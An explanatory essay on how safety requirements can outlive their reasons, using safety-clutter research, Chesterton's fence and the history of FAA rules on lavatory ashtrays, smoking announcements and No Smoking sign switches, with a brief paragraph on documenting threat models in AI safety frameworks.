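# Do safety requirements outlive their reasons? The airliner ashtray rule and AI safety rules

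## When a safety requirement outlives its reason

A safety requirement obliges someone to fit a device, follow a procedure or pass a test to reduce a danger. Governments write some into law, and companies write many more for themselves. Most stay in force long after the people who wrote them have moved on, and occasionally one outlasts the danger it was meant to reduce.

The usual example of a safety requirement that seems to have outlived its reason is the ashtray in an airliner's lavatory. The United States has banned smoking on scheduled flights since 2000, yet US rules still require an ashtray at every lavatory door, even on a new aircraft with a no-smoking sign nearby. The regulator keeps the requirement because some people smoke anyway and need somewhere to put out a cigarette other than a bin full of paper towels. So a rule that looks absurd can still be useful, and one that looks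 sensible can stop being useful, which is harder to spot because nobody makes fun of it. Both possibilities matter for artificial intelligence (AI), where lawmakers and companies are writing safety requirements for a technology that changes from month to month.

### Hazards, safeguards and reasons

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a pan of hot oil on a stove. A safeguard is a device, procedure or rule that should make the hazard less likely or less harmful, such as a lid within reach or a habit of never leaving the room while the oil is hot. The rationale of a requirement is the stated reason for it, meaning the hazard it addresses and how it should reduce that hazard. For example, "Keep a lid by the stove, because a lid starves burning oil of air" includes a rationale. If a household remembers only "Keep a lid by the stove" and later stops frying, it has no way to tell whether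 the lid still matters.

Few safeguards remove a hazard completely. The residual hazard is the danger that remains after a ban or another safeguard, for instance from people who break the ban. Some drivers exceed any speed limit, which is one reason roads with speed limits also have crash barriers. Defence in depth means using several independent safeguards so that one failure does not cause an accident. Two smoke alarms that share a battery are not independent, because a dead battery disables both. Under defence in depth, a safeguard such as a crash barrier can go unused for years and still be worth having.

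Many rules also rely on a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for the danger itself. For example, a fairground ride has a minimum height for riders. The operator cares about whether the restraint will hold a child, but measuring height is much quicker than testing the restraint on each child. The proxy works as long as height predicts whether the restraint fits. If the manufacturer redesigns the restraint, the minimum height may be wrong even though the children and the ride's speed haven't changed.

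### Four situations that look alike

People call a requirement "outdated" in at least four different situations, and the right response differs from one to the next.

Sometimes a requirement remains after the hazard has gone. In *How To Reduce Safety Clutter*, an interview on the podcast Safety Labs by Slice, Drew Rae, who studies safety at Griffith University in Queensland, describes an electric car checklist that requires workers to confirm that the fuel cap is on. Every day, the driver must either tick a false statement or do something meaningless. That line of the checklist is a vestigial requirement, one still in force although it no longer reduces any hazard that matters. The line about tyres on the same form may still be sound.

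Sometimes the hazard has shrunk but remains, which is essentially the regulator's reason for requiring the ashtray. A smoking ban reduces the number of lit cigarettes on board but doesn't eliminate them, and people who still light one have a motive to hide it. Whether to keep the safeguard then depends on whether the remaining hazard is large enough to justify the cost.

A third possibility is that another safeguard now serves the same purpose. David Provan, a former safety manager and a colleague of Rae's, describes an example in *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020). Drivers at one company filled in a form before each trip with their route and planned breaks, and a manager signed it. A couple of years later the company installed a system that tracked every vehicle live, monitored around the clock by an operations centre, but drivers went on filling in the form. When Provan asked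 why, he was told that the company needed to know where people were, and then, after a little more conversation, that it probably didn't need the form any more. The test is whether the older safeguard would still work if the newer one failed. If the tracking fails on remote roads and the form doesn't, the form is defence in depth, and abolishing it removes the backup. If the tracking covers everything the form used to cover, the form is vestigial.

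Finally, the hazard may remain while the proxy no longer tracks it. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026), a study of North American construction, gives the example of the total recordable incident rate, which counts reportable injuries against hours worked. Companies use it to judge the risk of serious injury and death and to compare one firm with another, but the evidence supports neither use. (The rate probably never tracked that risk well, so it may have been a poor proxy from the start rather than become one.) Deaths on building sites remain as real a danger as before. The remedy is a better measure, because scrapping the rate without replacing it would not help companies assess that danger.

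A safety requirement is vestigial when its hazard no longer exists, and sometimes when a newer safeguard has fully replaced it. A requirement may still be justified if its hazard has only shrunk, and one that relies on a bad proxy should be fixed rather than dropped. Much of the argument about "pointless" safety rules comes from treating these cases as the same.

### Five questions

To find out which situation a requirement is in, a reviewer can ask:

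1. What hazard was it for?
2. Does that hazard still exist, including among people who break the rules?
3. Does the requirement still reduce it?
4. What does keeping the requirement cost?
5. Who would notice if the answers changed?

The clause about rule-breakers is easy to skip, because it is tempting to assume that a banned thing no longer happens. The third question is the one that organisations most often answer with the wrong evidence. Managers at a mining site told Provan that their pre-task risk cards were working well, and when pressed for proof, they said that people were filling them in. Provan and the managers then went through a month of cards, about 8,000, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had written both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and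 ticked the boxes. A mine is full of hazards, so the cards still had a purpose, but they had stopped serving it, if they ever did, and the count of completed cards concealed that.

Workers can see the burden of safety requirements more easily than managers can. One worker told Raheemy and colleagues about a crew that held three meetings before starting a job. The first meeting began at 6:25, and the work began at 9:25. The meetings may also reduce safety, since a supervisor in a meeting is not watching the site.

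The people in charge of a safety requirement can't always tell when it has outlived its reason. Provan asked a company's safety team of about 150 people to rate about 25 of its own safety activities from one to five for how much they reduced risk. More than half of the activities got a neutral score.

### Why requirements persist

Blame is the most obvious reason officials keep useless safeguards. If an official removes a safeguard and an accident follows, everyone knows whose decision it was, whereas the burden of a useless safeguard is spread over thousands of people and nobody traces it back to the official who kept it. Rae became interested in the subject when a general manager for safety complained about "take 5s", short risk checklists that workers complete before a task. The manager could have introduced them on a whim. Removing them would have required the board's approval and proof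 that they didn't work, although nobody had asked for proof that they did. Mohammed Ibrahim Shire, then also at Griffith, said in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* that every organisation in the group's research had this double standard of evidence, and called the result a "ratchet effect".

Removing a requirement also takes work. A US agency that wants to delete a line from a regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and answer them, and it gains little by doing so. A regulator can also exempt one party from a rule that still applies to others, which removes much of the pressure to change the rule. The party with the best reason to campaign against a bad rule is usually the one that has just run into it. Once exempted, that party can stop campaigning, and the rule stays the same for the next applicant.

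People also forget why a requirement exists. A construction worker said of training that no longer matched the job that "it stays because it has always been there". Worse, organisations sometimes replace the forgotten reason with an invented one. Rae told Safety Labs by Slice about companies that kept a form because "the regulator wants it". That belief often rested on an old story about a prosecution that no current employee had witnessed. Rae has lost count of the times the regulator said it didn't want the form.

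### What the research on clutter and subtraction supports

Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker coined the term "safety clutter" in a 2018 paper for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the actual work safer. They described three ways in which it builds up. First, organisations duplicate safety activities. One subcontractor's worker had to sit through five inductions before reaching the site. Second, organisations generalise, applying a rule where its hazard is absent. In one story Rae had heard, a manager who needed to tick off a rule about working at height asked a crew with no such work to put up a ladder. Third, organisations over-specify, adding a step to a procedure after each mishap until it fits no job exactly.

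The evidence on clutter comes from researchers who had spent weeks or months watching ordinary work at different companies. They pooled their observations, looked for patterns, and tried out their tentative conclusions on safety practitioners, but they never ran a dedicated study of clutter. Their method is a reasonable way to discover that clutter exists and to form ideas about its causes, but it doesn't show how common clutter is. Provan and Rae also differ in tone on whether clutter does harm. Provan has told an audience that it makes organisations less safe, while Rae calls this the area where they have the least evidence.

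Raheemy and colleagues later divided clutter into 11 types. One is "obsolete" clutter, meaning practices that continue from habit after the context, technology or methods have changed. "Today's clutter was often yesterday's safety solution", they write. They held three focus groups of about seven hours each with 29 experienced construction safety practitioners, and one researcher spent some 200 hours shadowing crews at 11 sites, with 26 participants. They chose the sites for variety, so their results can't show how common clutter is either, and they recorded people's judgments of what was useless without measuring injuries. They also stress that clutter is usually a particular feature of an activity and seldom the whole activity, which fits the fuel cap well.

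The most discouraging evidence comes from Rae's attempts to fix the problem. The 2018 paper had recommended controlled trials so that companies could drop an activity once they had good evidence that it failed. Rae's group ran such trials and concluded that some specific activities were doing harm, but the companies that had worked hard to support the trials are still using those activities. Rae doesn't say how many companies this describes, so it is closer to testimony than to a research result, but it comes from someone who had hoped for the opposite.

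A more basic explanation is that people often don't think of removing things. In a post about the research, the engineer Leidy Klotz traces the idea to building a toy bridge with his young son. If one tower is too short, the builder can add a block to it or take one off the other tower, but adding tends to come to mind first. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (Adams, Converse and colleagues, 2021), which Klotz co-wrote, reports eight experiments that tested this. Participants had to improve something, and taking a component away was a good solution. According to the abstract in *Nature*, they were less likely to find that solution when the task didn't cue them to consider subtraction, when they had only one chance rather than several to see what was wrong with adding, or when they were under a heavier mental load. So they tended to miss it because they stopped searching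 too early, not because they had a fixed dislike of subtraction.

It is unclear how far this carries over. *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (2021), a commentary in the same journal, questions whether the bias always applies, noting that people who imagine how events might have gone differently more readily undo something they did than add something they failed to do. The experiments also explain only why requirements persist when people overlook the option of removing them. The general manager who hated take 5s had not overlooked it. A reminder helps when people have overlooked an option, but not when they are afraid to take it.

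Neither line of work shows much about regulators. The clutter researchers studied companies, which had created most of their clutter themselves, and the experiments tested individuals on set tasks. Adams and colleagues mention institutional red tape only as something the bias may help to explain. Regulators work under different conditions, because they often have to publish their reasons, and firms that dislike a rule will tell them so, which is a clear cue to consider removing it. But regulators don't bear the cost of compliance, and they take a large share of the blame for crashes. SHINe, a research network at RMIT University in Melbourne, has since interviewed regulators, contractors, clients and unions. Lingard's *What is safety clutter, really?* describes broad agreement among them that clutter is a problem, though the agreement is about construction firms' safety systems. None of these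 studies was designed to count how many government safety rules are vestigial.

### Chesterton's fence

The classic argument against deleting requirements more freely comes from the English essayist G. K. Chesterton. In *The Thing*, Chesterton (1929) imagined a fence across a road and a reformer who says, "I don't see the use of this; let us clear it away." A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first can explain what the fence is for, because somebody put it there for a reason and nobody can judge that reason without knowing it.

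The argument is especially strong for safety, because a safeguard against a rare event looks useless nearly all the time, and its value is even harder to see when it works well. Chesterton still accepted that someone who knows how an institution arose may properly conclude that its purposes were bad, or that it no longer serves them. On Wikipedia's page about Chesterton's fence, editors advise anyone who wants to delete a page or change a policy to research its history first and, if the original problem has gone, to argue on that ground.

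But records get lost. On a strict reading, a rule whose file has disappeared would be safer from repeal than one with a well-documented reason, which rewards bad record-keeping. Guessing the reason is a poor substitute, since people can think up a plausible purpose for almost any rule. It seems better to treat the principle as a duty to search, with more effort where a mistaken removal could kill someone, than as a permanent veto. If the search fails, the reviewer can still check whether the requirement reduces any present hazard. The principle also places the burden only on whoever removes a rule, and Shire's complaint was that organisations already ask for evidence only at removal. Anyone who takes Chesterton seriously should also want whoever creates a rule to write down the reason.

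People working on AI safety have begun to write down some of the reasons for their requirements. A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by what route and with what abilities, and it is the closest thing many AI requirements have to a rationale. An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, and developers and others use the results to judge its risk. A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when they appear. If a framework includes the threat model behind each evaluation, later readers can check whether the route to harm is still open. Readers who have only the test and the pass mark will first have to reconstruct the reason for the test.

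## The lavatory ashtray rule

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, wrote two overlapping rules that require lavatory ashtrays. One covers how manufacturers design airliners, and the other covers what airlines must keep on the aircraft they already fly. The FAA's reasons are mostly in the documents for the second rule, because airlines kept asking the agency to relax it and the agency had to respond.

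### The design standard and the directive

The design standard is 14 CFR 25.853, the *Compartment interiors* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, which a manufacturer must meet before the FAA will certify a new airliner or large business jet. The version current on July 16, 2026 has two paragraphs about smoking. Paragraph (f) begins "Smoking is not allowed in lavatories" and then requires enough ashtrays for everyone seated in a smoking section, if the aircraft has one. Paragraph (g) requires a removable ashtray in an easily noticed place on or near the outer side of every lavatory door, "regardless of whether smoking is allowed in any other part of the airplane". One ashtray may serve several doors if people can readily see it from the cabin side of each.

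By contrast, the FAA issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in aircraft of a particular design, and operators must correct the condition however old their aircraft are. The FAA issued Directive 74-08-09 in 1974 and revised it in 1995, 1996 and 2012. It covers every transport category airplane (the class that includes airliners) with a lavatory that has a bin for paper or linen, whatever the policy on smoking. An airline that removed all its lavatory bins would no longer be subject to the directive, but paragraph (g) would still apply.

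The two rules largely repeat each other for a new airliner. When a commenter complained about this, the FAA replied in *Airworthiness Directives; Transport Category Airplanes* (1995) that repeating the requirements "emphasizes their importance and makes it less likely that they will be overlooked". The researchers who study safety clutter would call that duplication. The FAA thought the burden trivial, since for most of the directive's requirements an operator only has to sign the aircraft's log once.

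Both rules also apply more widely than the smoking ban. The ban covers scheduled flights and some charters, while the design standard also covers large business jets, whose owners may let people smoke. The ashtray has an ordinary use on those jets, so whether the rule has outlived its reason is a question about airliners.

### Why the FAA put an ashtray outside a no-smoking room

The FAA introduced the lavatory-door ashtray in 1974 as a fire precaution, in the same directive that told airlines to put "No Smoking" signs on lavatory doors. People often take the ashtray for a leftover from the days when passengers could smoke on board. Earlier rules did treat ashtrays as a convenience for smokers. The FAA's *Compartment interiors* (1965) required ashtrays in compartments where people could smoke and a sign against smoking in all others.

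People usually connect the ashtray rule with the fire on Varig Flight 820, a Boeing 707 that came down just short of Paris in July 1973 after smoke had filled the cabin. The accident killed 123 people. French investigators placed the start of the fire in the washbasin unit of a rear lavatory and left two causes open, an electrical fault and a careless passenger. The popular account, that somebody dropped a lit cigarette into a lavatory bin, may be right but was never established. *Airplane Cabin Fire Protection* (1985), a later FAA rule that recounts the history, states only that the fire began in a lavatory area. The FAA's response to the accident covered both possible causes, since it also ordered inspections and repairs of electrical components in the lavatories of certain models.

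The case for the ashtray doesn't depend on Varig, however. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport Category Airplanes* (1996) attributes the directive to "numerous fires" in lavatory bins, which started when passengers or crew dropped smoking materials into them. Bin fires give off toxic smoke and can spread to critical parts of the aircraft.

The 1974 directive required airlines to put "No Smoking" signs on both sides of each lavatory door and a "No Cigarette Disposal" sign at each bin. A crew member had to announce that nobody could smoke in the lavatories. Airlines had to fit the ashtray within 180 days. Mechanics had to check every 1,000 flying hours that the bin's doors fitted, sealed and latched, so that they would contain a fire.

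The ashtray makes most sense if one pictures a passenger in 1974 who is legally smoking in row 20 and gets up to use the lavatory. A sign at the door forbids smoking inside, and the first bin past the door is full of paper towels. An ashtray on the outside of the door gives the passenger somewhere to put the cigarette before going in.

### The 1983 fires and the new equipment

Two more fires, both in June 1983, persuaded the FAA that the directive wasn't enough. On June 2 an Air Canada DC-9 caught fire in flight and landed at Cincinnati, where 23 people died. The FAA counts it as a lavatory fire, but investigators never found out what started it. On June 25 an aircraft caught fire on the ground at Tampa, and everyone got out unhurt. The FAA then surveyed lavatory bins across the US airline fleet and found that wear had reduced their ability to contain a fire, even though airlines had been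 required for nine years to inspect them every 1,000 hours.

In 1985 the FAA adopted Amendment 121-185, which required airlines to install a smoke detector in every lavatory by October 1986 and an automatic fire extinguisher in every lavatory bin by April 1987. The extinguisher can be as simple as a small charged bulb with a plug that melts in the heat and releases the contents into the bin. Amendment 25-74, explained in the FAA's *Airplane Cabin Fire Protection* (1991), made the same equipment part of the design standard for new airplane types with 20 or more passenger seats.

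The FAA presented the new devices as additions. It kept the requirement for a fire-resistant bin, even though its own survey had just shown that bins deteriorate, because "containment capability, degraded or not, delays the propagation of fire". It also kept the ashtray, which may keep a careless smoker's cigarette out of the bin. If the cigarette starts a fire in the bin anyway, the bin should contain it, the extinguisher should put it out, and the detector should alert a flight attendant.

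The FAA had modest expectations of lavatory smoke detectors. In 1985 it described them as an aid to the crew's own eyes and noses, and it accepted models of the kind sold for houses. It also said that an airline needn't interrupt its schedule to repair a broken one, since the detectors have no "immediate or critical bearing on safety of flight". Several commenters also expected detectors to deter people from smoking in the lavatory.

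### Airlines ask to drop the ashtray

Congress banned smoking on US flights in stages. In 1988 the ban covered domestic flights of up to two hours, and in 1990 it expanded to nearly all domestic flights. Since 2000 it has covered every scheduled passenger flight within, to or from the United States. The airlines complained about the ashtray in the mid-1990s, when most domestic passengers already flew smoke-free but many international passengers didn't.

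In the comments on the 1995 revision, one US airline asked for permission to remove the ashtrays, especially on no-smoking flights, where missing ashtrays had caused delays. It proposed that the FAA reclassify ashtrays as "passenger convenience items", which would have let the airline treat a missing one like a broken reading light. The FAA refused, replying that someone might still have a lit cigarette on board, either because they ignored the ban or because they didn't know about it. It added that "previous experience and reports" showed a high probability that such people would use the lavatory bin if they had no safe and convenient alternative. The FAA welcomed no-smoking policies but said they were "not meant to be a substitute for required equipment".

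A year later several commenters tried again. They wanted a guarantee that no aircraft would be grounded for lack of "a component that does not affect the airworthiness of the airplane". The FAA rejected that description. It answered that the ashtray gives people "a safe, convenient, and obvious place to dispose of smoking material", especially where passengers, crew or maintenance staff don't obey the smoking rules. The popular version of the story mentions only passengers, but a mechanic who smokes while working on a parked aircraft can also start a fire in a bin.

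The reason people now give for the ashtray, that some passengers smoke anyway, dates back to at least 1995, when the FAA used it to refuse a request to drop the requirement on smoke-free flights. The FAA gave the same reason again the following year. It probably didn't invent this reason after the original one had gone, as regulators sometimes do, because the 1974 directive already allowed for people ignoring the signs. Otherwise, there would have been no need for fire-resistant bins.

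In 1996 the FAA did give airlines time to replace a missing ashtray. Until then the directive had made no allowance for one. The revision let an aircraft with one lavatory-door ashtray fly for three days without it, and let an aircraft with several fly for ten days with one missing. The agency based these limits on how long an aircraft might take to get back to a base where mechanics could fit a new ashtray. Small aircraft on short routes pass through a base every few days, whereas a large one might shuttle between two foreign cities for more than a week. The FAA wouldn't extend the allowance to two missing ashtrays. It wrote that losing one through damage or "deliberate pilfering" was understandable, but that an airline that regularly lost two from the same aircraft should look at its maintenance.

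It also refused to include the usual clause that lets an operator propose another way to achieve the same level of safety, saying that nobody had proposed an acceptable one in more than 20 years.

By 2010 the agency had changed its mind on that point. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport Category Airplanes* (2010) proposed adding the clause because the smoking ban meant that the risk "has been reduced significantly". It also proposed longer grace periods because the agency had heard that the existing ones might be "overly conservative and burdensome". (The notice mistakenly dates the no-smoking regulation, part 252, to after the 1996 revision, but the 1995 revision already cites it. The new development was the ban's extension in 2000.) Both changes took effect in March 2012 through the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Various Transport Category Airplanes* (2012).

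This is roughly what one hopes a regulator will do when a hazard shrinks. It acknowledged that the danger was smaller and relaxed the terms, but kept the requirement because it judged that "an unsafe condition continues to exist or could develop". However, it took about ten years after the full smoking ban to acknowledge that the danger was smaller, and it didn't estimate by how much.

### Does a missing ashtray ground an aircraft?

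A missing lavatory ashtray no longer always prevents an airliner from taking off, though articles about the rule often claim that it does. The claim was fairly accurate before July 1996, and the airline that complained in 1995 had had flights delayed for this reason.

| Period | Aircraft with one lavatory door | Aircraft with several lavatory doors |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 1996 | No allowance | No allowance |
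| July 1996 to March 2012 | 3 days | 10 days, if only one ashtray is missing |
| Since March 2012 | 10 days | Up to half may be missing; the airline must replace half of those within 3 days and the rest within 10 |

If three of an aircraft's six lavatory-door ashtrays go missing, it may keep flying, but the airline must replace half of the missing ashtrays within three days and the rest within ten. The FAA told pilots' representatives that operators must round fractions up, so the airline has three days to replace two ashtrays and ten days to replace the third.

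It is less clear whether the aircraft can fly with four of the six missing. The directive allows an aircraft with several lavatory doors to fly with "up to 50 percent" of its ashtrays missing, and on an ordinary reading four out of six is too many. But when the airlines' trade association asked for simpler wording, the FAA replied that the paragraph already gives operators three days to act if more than half are missing, and that the association's version could ground an aircraft that had lost both of its two ashtrays. The three-day allowance is hard to find in the paragraph itself, so a cautious airline would presumably fit an ashtray before the next flight. It could take one from elsewhere in the cabin, since the FAA confirmed in 1996 that operators may move ashtrays as long as people can see one from each lavatory door.

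An airline can also ask for a different schedule if it has data showing that the schedule is safe enough. In practice, the airline has to fix a missing ashtray by a deadline, much as it does with many other defects.

### Does the ashtray still reduce the danger?

The ashtray was useful both for people who carried a legally lit cigarette into the lavatory and for people who smoked there against the rules. The smoking ban eliminated the first group on US airlines, but crews still catch passengers smoking and vaping in lavatories. The ban alone therefore doesn't make the ashtray rule vestigial, though the rule would be vestigial if the ashtray did nothing about the remaining hazard.

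The ashtray's location is a serious reason to suspect this. Both rules put it on or near the entry side of the door, where people in the cabin can see it. That suits a passenger who arrives with a cigarette and wants to get rid of it before going in. Someone who smokes secretly does so inside, with the door locked, and would have to open the door and put out the cigarette in full view of the cabin to use the ashtray. The tap, the toilet bowl and the bin are all closer and more private. The tap and the toilet bowl are harmless places to put out a cigarette, but the FAA is worried about the bin.

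The ashtray could still help in a few situations. A flight attendant who catches a smoker needs somewhere to put the cigarette. A passenger connecting from a country with looser smoking habits may light up at the seat without thinking. Maintenance staff who smoke on board aren't hiding behind a locked door and have no particular reason to avoid the ashtray. These cases are plausible and match the people the FAA named in the 1990s, but the group is smaller and more varied than "people who smoke anyway" suggests.

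Nothing in the directive's revisions shows that offenders use the ashtray. The agency's evidence was the "previous experience and reports" it mentioned in 1995, and it gave no numbers. Those reports describe what people do when there's no ashtray, not what a secret smoker does when there is one outside the door. Counting the passengers whom crews catch smoking wouldn't settle it either, because the count wouldn't show where they put their cigarettes. An airline could find out cheaply by having its cleaners record, for a few months, how many cigarette ends they find in lavatory-door ashtrays and how many in the bins. If they find cigarette ends only in the bins, the ashtrays aren't working. If they find none in either, the hazard may be nearly gone.

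Another argument for dropping the ashtray is that the detectors and extinguishers have made it redundant. That depends on whether the same faults can disable all of these safeguards. The ashtray has no battery, sensor or charge to leak away, so the faults that disable the other devices don't affect it. It also acts earlier, by keeping the fire from starting. But unlike the extinguisher and the bin, it works only if the smoker uses it.

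The other devices do fail. In its 1991 analysis, the FAA assumed that the detector and the bin extinguisher would each be only 80 percent effective in preventing a catastrophic fire, because smoke might not rise to the detector and an extinguisher might be misaligned. One commenter on that rule cited allegations that smokers had disabled detectors. Another commenter pointed out in 1995 that passengers and crew, not detectors, had discovered many of the lavatory fires reported since 1974. However, airlines didn't have to fit detectors until October 1986, so some of those aircraft may not have had one. The FAA also reported in 1991 that cabin staff find nearly all lavatory fires early enough to put them out. The ashtray is therefore a backup to equipment that works most of the time and to a crew that usually notices fires.

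The ashtray is close to useless for vapes. An electronic cigarette has no burning end to put out, and a person who has finished with it puts it back in a pocket. The fire hazard is the lithium battery, and a small ashtray does not help with an overheating battery. The FAA's *Interior Parts and Components Fire Protection for Transport Category Airplanes* (2023) described a rapidly increasing number of lithium battery fires and proposed making hidden parts of the cabin harder to ignite. If a passenger throws a faulty vape into the lavatory bin, the bin and its extinguisher are the safeguards that matter. If the people who once smoked in lavatories now vape there, the ashtray is needed even less, although just as many people are breaking the ban.

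### A break-even sum

Even if the benefit is small, it may still exceed the cost. The FAA seems never to have published a cost for the ashtray. The 2012 revision estimates $85 per aircraft for the signs and $170 for each round of bin inspections, but gives no figure for ashtrays. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year needs three rounds of inspections, or about $510 a year, so the inspections are probably the expensive part of the directive. The comparison below therefore uses assumed figures for the ashtray, which readers can replace with their own.

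If an ashtray costs $30 per lavatory door per year, including the part, the fuel to carry it and occasional replacement, then a US fleet of 7,500 airliners with three lavatory doors each would spend $675,000 a year on ashtrays. If a catastrophic lavatory fire kills 100 people and destroys a $50 million aircraft, and each death is valued at $13 million, the loss is $1.35 billion, or 2,000 times the annual cost. The ashtrays would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented one such fire across the whole fleet every 2,000 years.

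That sounds like an easy target, and it can be checked against the disaster rate the FAA calculated in 1991 to justify the detectors and extinguishers. The FAA counted two catastrophic lavatory fires worldwide between 1973 and 1990, one on Varig and one on Air Canada, in a fleet that averaged 6,340 aircraft over 17 years. That is about one disaster per 54,000 aircraft-years. The ashtray's target, one per 15 million aircraft-years, is about 280 times rarer, so the ashtray is worth its cost if it now prevents at least one in 280 of the disasters that would happen at the old rate.

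The ashtray prevents a disaster only if a cigarette would have started it, somebody is still smoking, the bin's extinguisher and the detector both fail, and the smoker would use an ashtray if there were one but the bin if there weren't. The table multiplies a guess for each condition. Only the guess about the extinguisher and detector has any official basis, the FAA's 80 percent.

| Assumption | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
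|---|---|---|
| Share of past lavatory disasters that a cigarette started | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Careless smoking around lavatories now, relative to 1973–1990 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Share of those fires that detectors and extinguishers fail to stop | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Share of smokers whom the ashtray keeps from using the bin | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of old-rate disasters that the ashtray prevents | 1/800 | 1/200 |

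With the pessimistic guesses, the ashtray misses the target of one in 280 by a factor of nearly three, and it would break even only if it cost about $10 per door per year. With the optimistic guesses, it narrowly meets the target. If smoking around lavatories has fallen to a hundredth of its old level rather than a tenth, which is quite possible, the ashtray misses the target in both columns.

The sum leaves out smaller fires, which can force a plane to divert, and counting them would slightly strengthen the case for the ashtray. It also uses a rate based on two accidents, neither of which investigators firmly attributed to a cigarette. In 2023 the FAA noted that no passenger airliner had suffered a catastrophic in-flight fire of any kind since a Swissair accident in 1998. That record doesn't show whether the ashtray is still needed, because we would expect a long quiet period both if the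 ashtray had become pointless and if all the safeguards together were working well.

The ashtray's benefit is weak because it depends on four uncertain fractions. The ashtray is therefore not obviously worthwhile, although people who enjoy the story tend to imply that it is. But if the requirement is a mistake, it costs about $675,000 a year on these figures, or less than a tenth of a cent per passenger if US airlines carry some 900 million passengers a year. To remove it, the FAA would have to spend staff time on a rulemaking, and it might be blamed for the next bin fire. The cheap cigarette-end count would be a better use of the effort.

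### Proposals to rewrite the rule

The FAA has had a chance to delete paragraph (g) but has so far proposed to keep it. In 2019 it proposed replacing most of section 25.853 with simpler standards that state the result a manufacturer must achieve instead of the test it must run. A supplemental notice in 2023 describes the current flammability regulations as complicated, sometimes redundant and possibly obsolete for current designs. In the new version, paragraph (g) becomes paragraph (f)(2), with the same wording. The 2023 notice gives no reason for keeping it. The agency may have reconsidered the ashtray and still wanted it, or the drafters, who were interested in how materials burn, may have just copied the paragraph across. As of July 16, 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still had the old section, so the proposal had not become law.

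On June 26, 2026 the FAA published a second, more recent proposal, which would modernise many of the certification standards for large aircraft (docket FAA-2026-0430). The FAA wants to grant fewer exemptions and special conditions for each new design by writing the most common ones into the standards. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* lists lavatory fire protection among the subjects. Neither the FAA's abstract nor AVweb's article mentions ashtrays, so it is unclear whether the proposal would change paragraph (g). The agency extended the comment deadline to September 24, and the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* listed no final rule on the subject in mid-September.

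### An announcement with an obsolete cue

A less famous requirement in Directive 74-08-09 is much easier to call outdated than the ashtray rule. A crew member must tell everyone on board that they may not smoke in the lavatories, immediately after the "No Smoking" sign goes off following take-off. That timing made sense in 1974 because passengers could light up once the sign went off, so this was the last useful moment to remind them that smoking was still banned in the lavatories.

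On a scheduled US flight today, the no-smoking sign has no reason to turn off, and since 2024 the FAA's rules have allowed aircraft on which it stays lit permanently. The directive's deadline for the announcement depends on the sign turning off, so, read literally, it would let the crew of such an aircraft put off the announcement for ever. The directive requires the announcement before each take-off on aircraft with no sign, but that exception doesn't cover aircraft whose sign is always lit.

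The FAA restated this sentence in the 2012 revision, two years after it had cited the smoking ban as a reason to relax other parts of the same directive. This seems unlikely to cause harm, because the announcement is still a reasonable precaution and making it early satisfies the directive. The FAA could also fix the sentence easily by extending to every aircraft the words "prior to each takeoff", which are already in the clause for aircraft without a sign.

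## The switch for the "No Smoking" sign

Until October 2024, the FAA required airliners to have a "No Smoking" sign that the crew could turn off, even though the sign had to stay lit throughout every scheduled US flight. The lavatory ashtray may still catch an occasional cigarette, but the switch no longer had any use on an airliner. For nearly 30 years, airlines and manufacturers asked for permission to do without it, and the FAA repeatedly agreed without changing the rule.

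### What the switch was for

When passengers could smoke for part of a flight, the crew needed a way to tell them when to stop and when they could start again. The FAA prohibited smoking during take-off and landing, so the crew lit the sign for those phases and turned it off in between, which they couldn't have done with a printed placard.

A placard is enough on an aircraft where smoking is never allowed. The FAA's rules for small aeroplanes and helicopters therefore required a switch only if the aircraft allowed smoking. According to the FAA in the Federal Register (2024), the rule for large aircraft was the same until 1990.

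That year the FAA moved the requirements for smoking signs from section 25.853, which mainly covers interior materials, to section 25.791, which covers signs for passengers. One commenter worried that the move would obscure them, and the FAA replied that it would make them "less likely to be overlooked". The new section 25.791 required a placard in aircraft that prohibit smoking and a sign in aircraft that allow it. In the next sentence, the FAA wrote that signs notifying people when smoking is prohibited "must be operable by a member of the flightcrew", without limiting this to aircraft that allow smoking. So a manufacturer that put a lit sign in a smoke-free aircraft now had to give it a switch.

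The FAA probably didn't intend this. In its explanation it discussed whether one pilot or both should be able to operate the sign, but not whether a smoke-free aircraft needed a switch at all. It had proposed the new section in 1984, when smoking on board was still common, and it adopted the final version in July 1990, after Congress had banned smoking on nearly all domestic flights. The requirement therefore spread to smoke-free aircraft just as they were becoming normal. (The FAA had also proposed to require lavatory-door ashtrays only on aircraft that allow smoking, but it dropped that idea before the final rule.)

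### Two ways around the rule

A permanently lit sign conflicted with two sets of rules. The manufacturer needed relief from section 25.791, which governed the design of the aircraft, and the airline needed relief from the operating rules, which required that the crew be able to turn the sign on and off.

Manufacturers used equivalent-safety findings, which allow the FAA to certify a design that doesn't comply with a particular provision if something else about the design makes up for it. In 1992 a manufacturer asked to install permanently lit signs on certain models, and the FAA concluded that they were as safe as placards. It later made four more such findings for other models.

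Delta got the first exemption in 1995 and American got one in 1999, both after banning smoking on all their own flights. By August 2024 the FAA had issued 57 exemptions, of which 44 were active. Until recently, most lasted only two years. An airline that kept a two-year exemption going from 1995 to 2024 would have renewed it about 14 times.

Both kinds of relief reduced the pressure to change the rule, as exemptions tend to. An equivalent-safety finding freed the manufacturer from the switch requirement but not the airlines that bought its planes, and an airline's exemption did not cover the next airline. Copying a petition that Delta had already won was surely easier than persuading the FAA to rewrite a regulation. The work was spread thinly over dozens of applicants and the FAA staff who had to assess every request. The FAA called the process "time-consuming and burdensome" but gave no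 figure for the burden.

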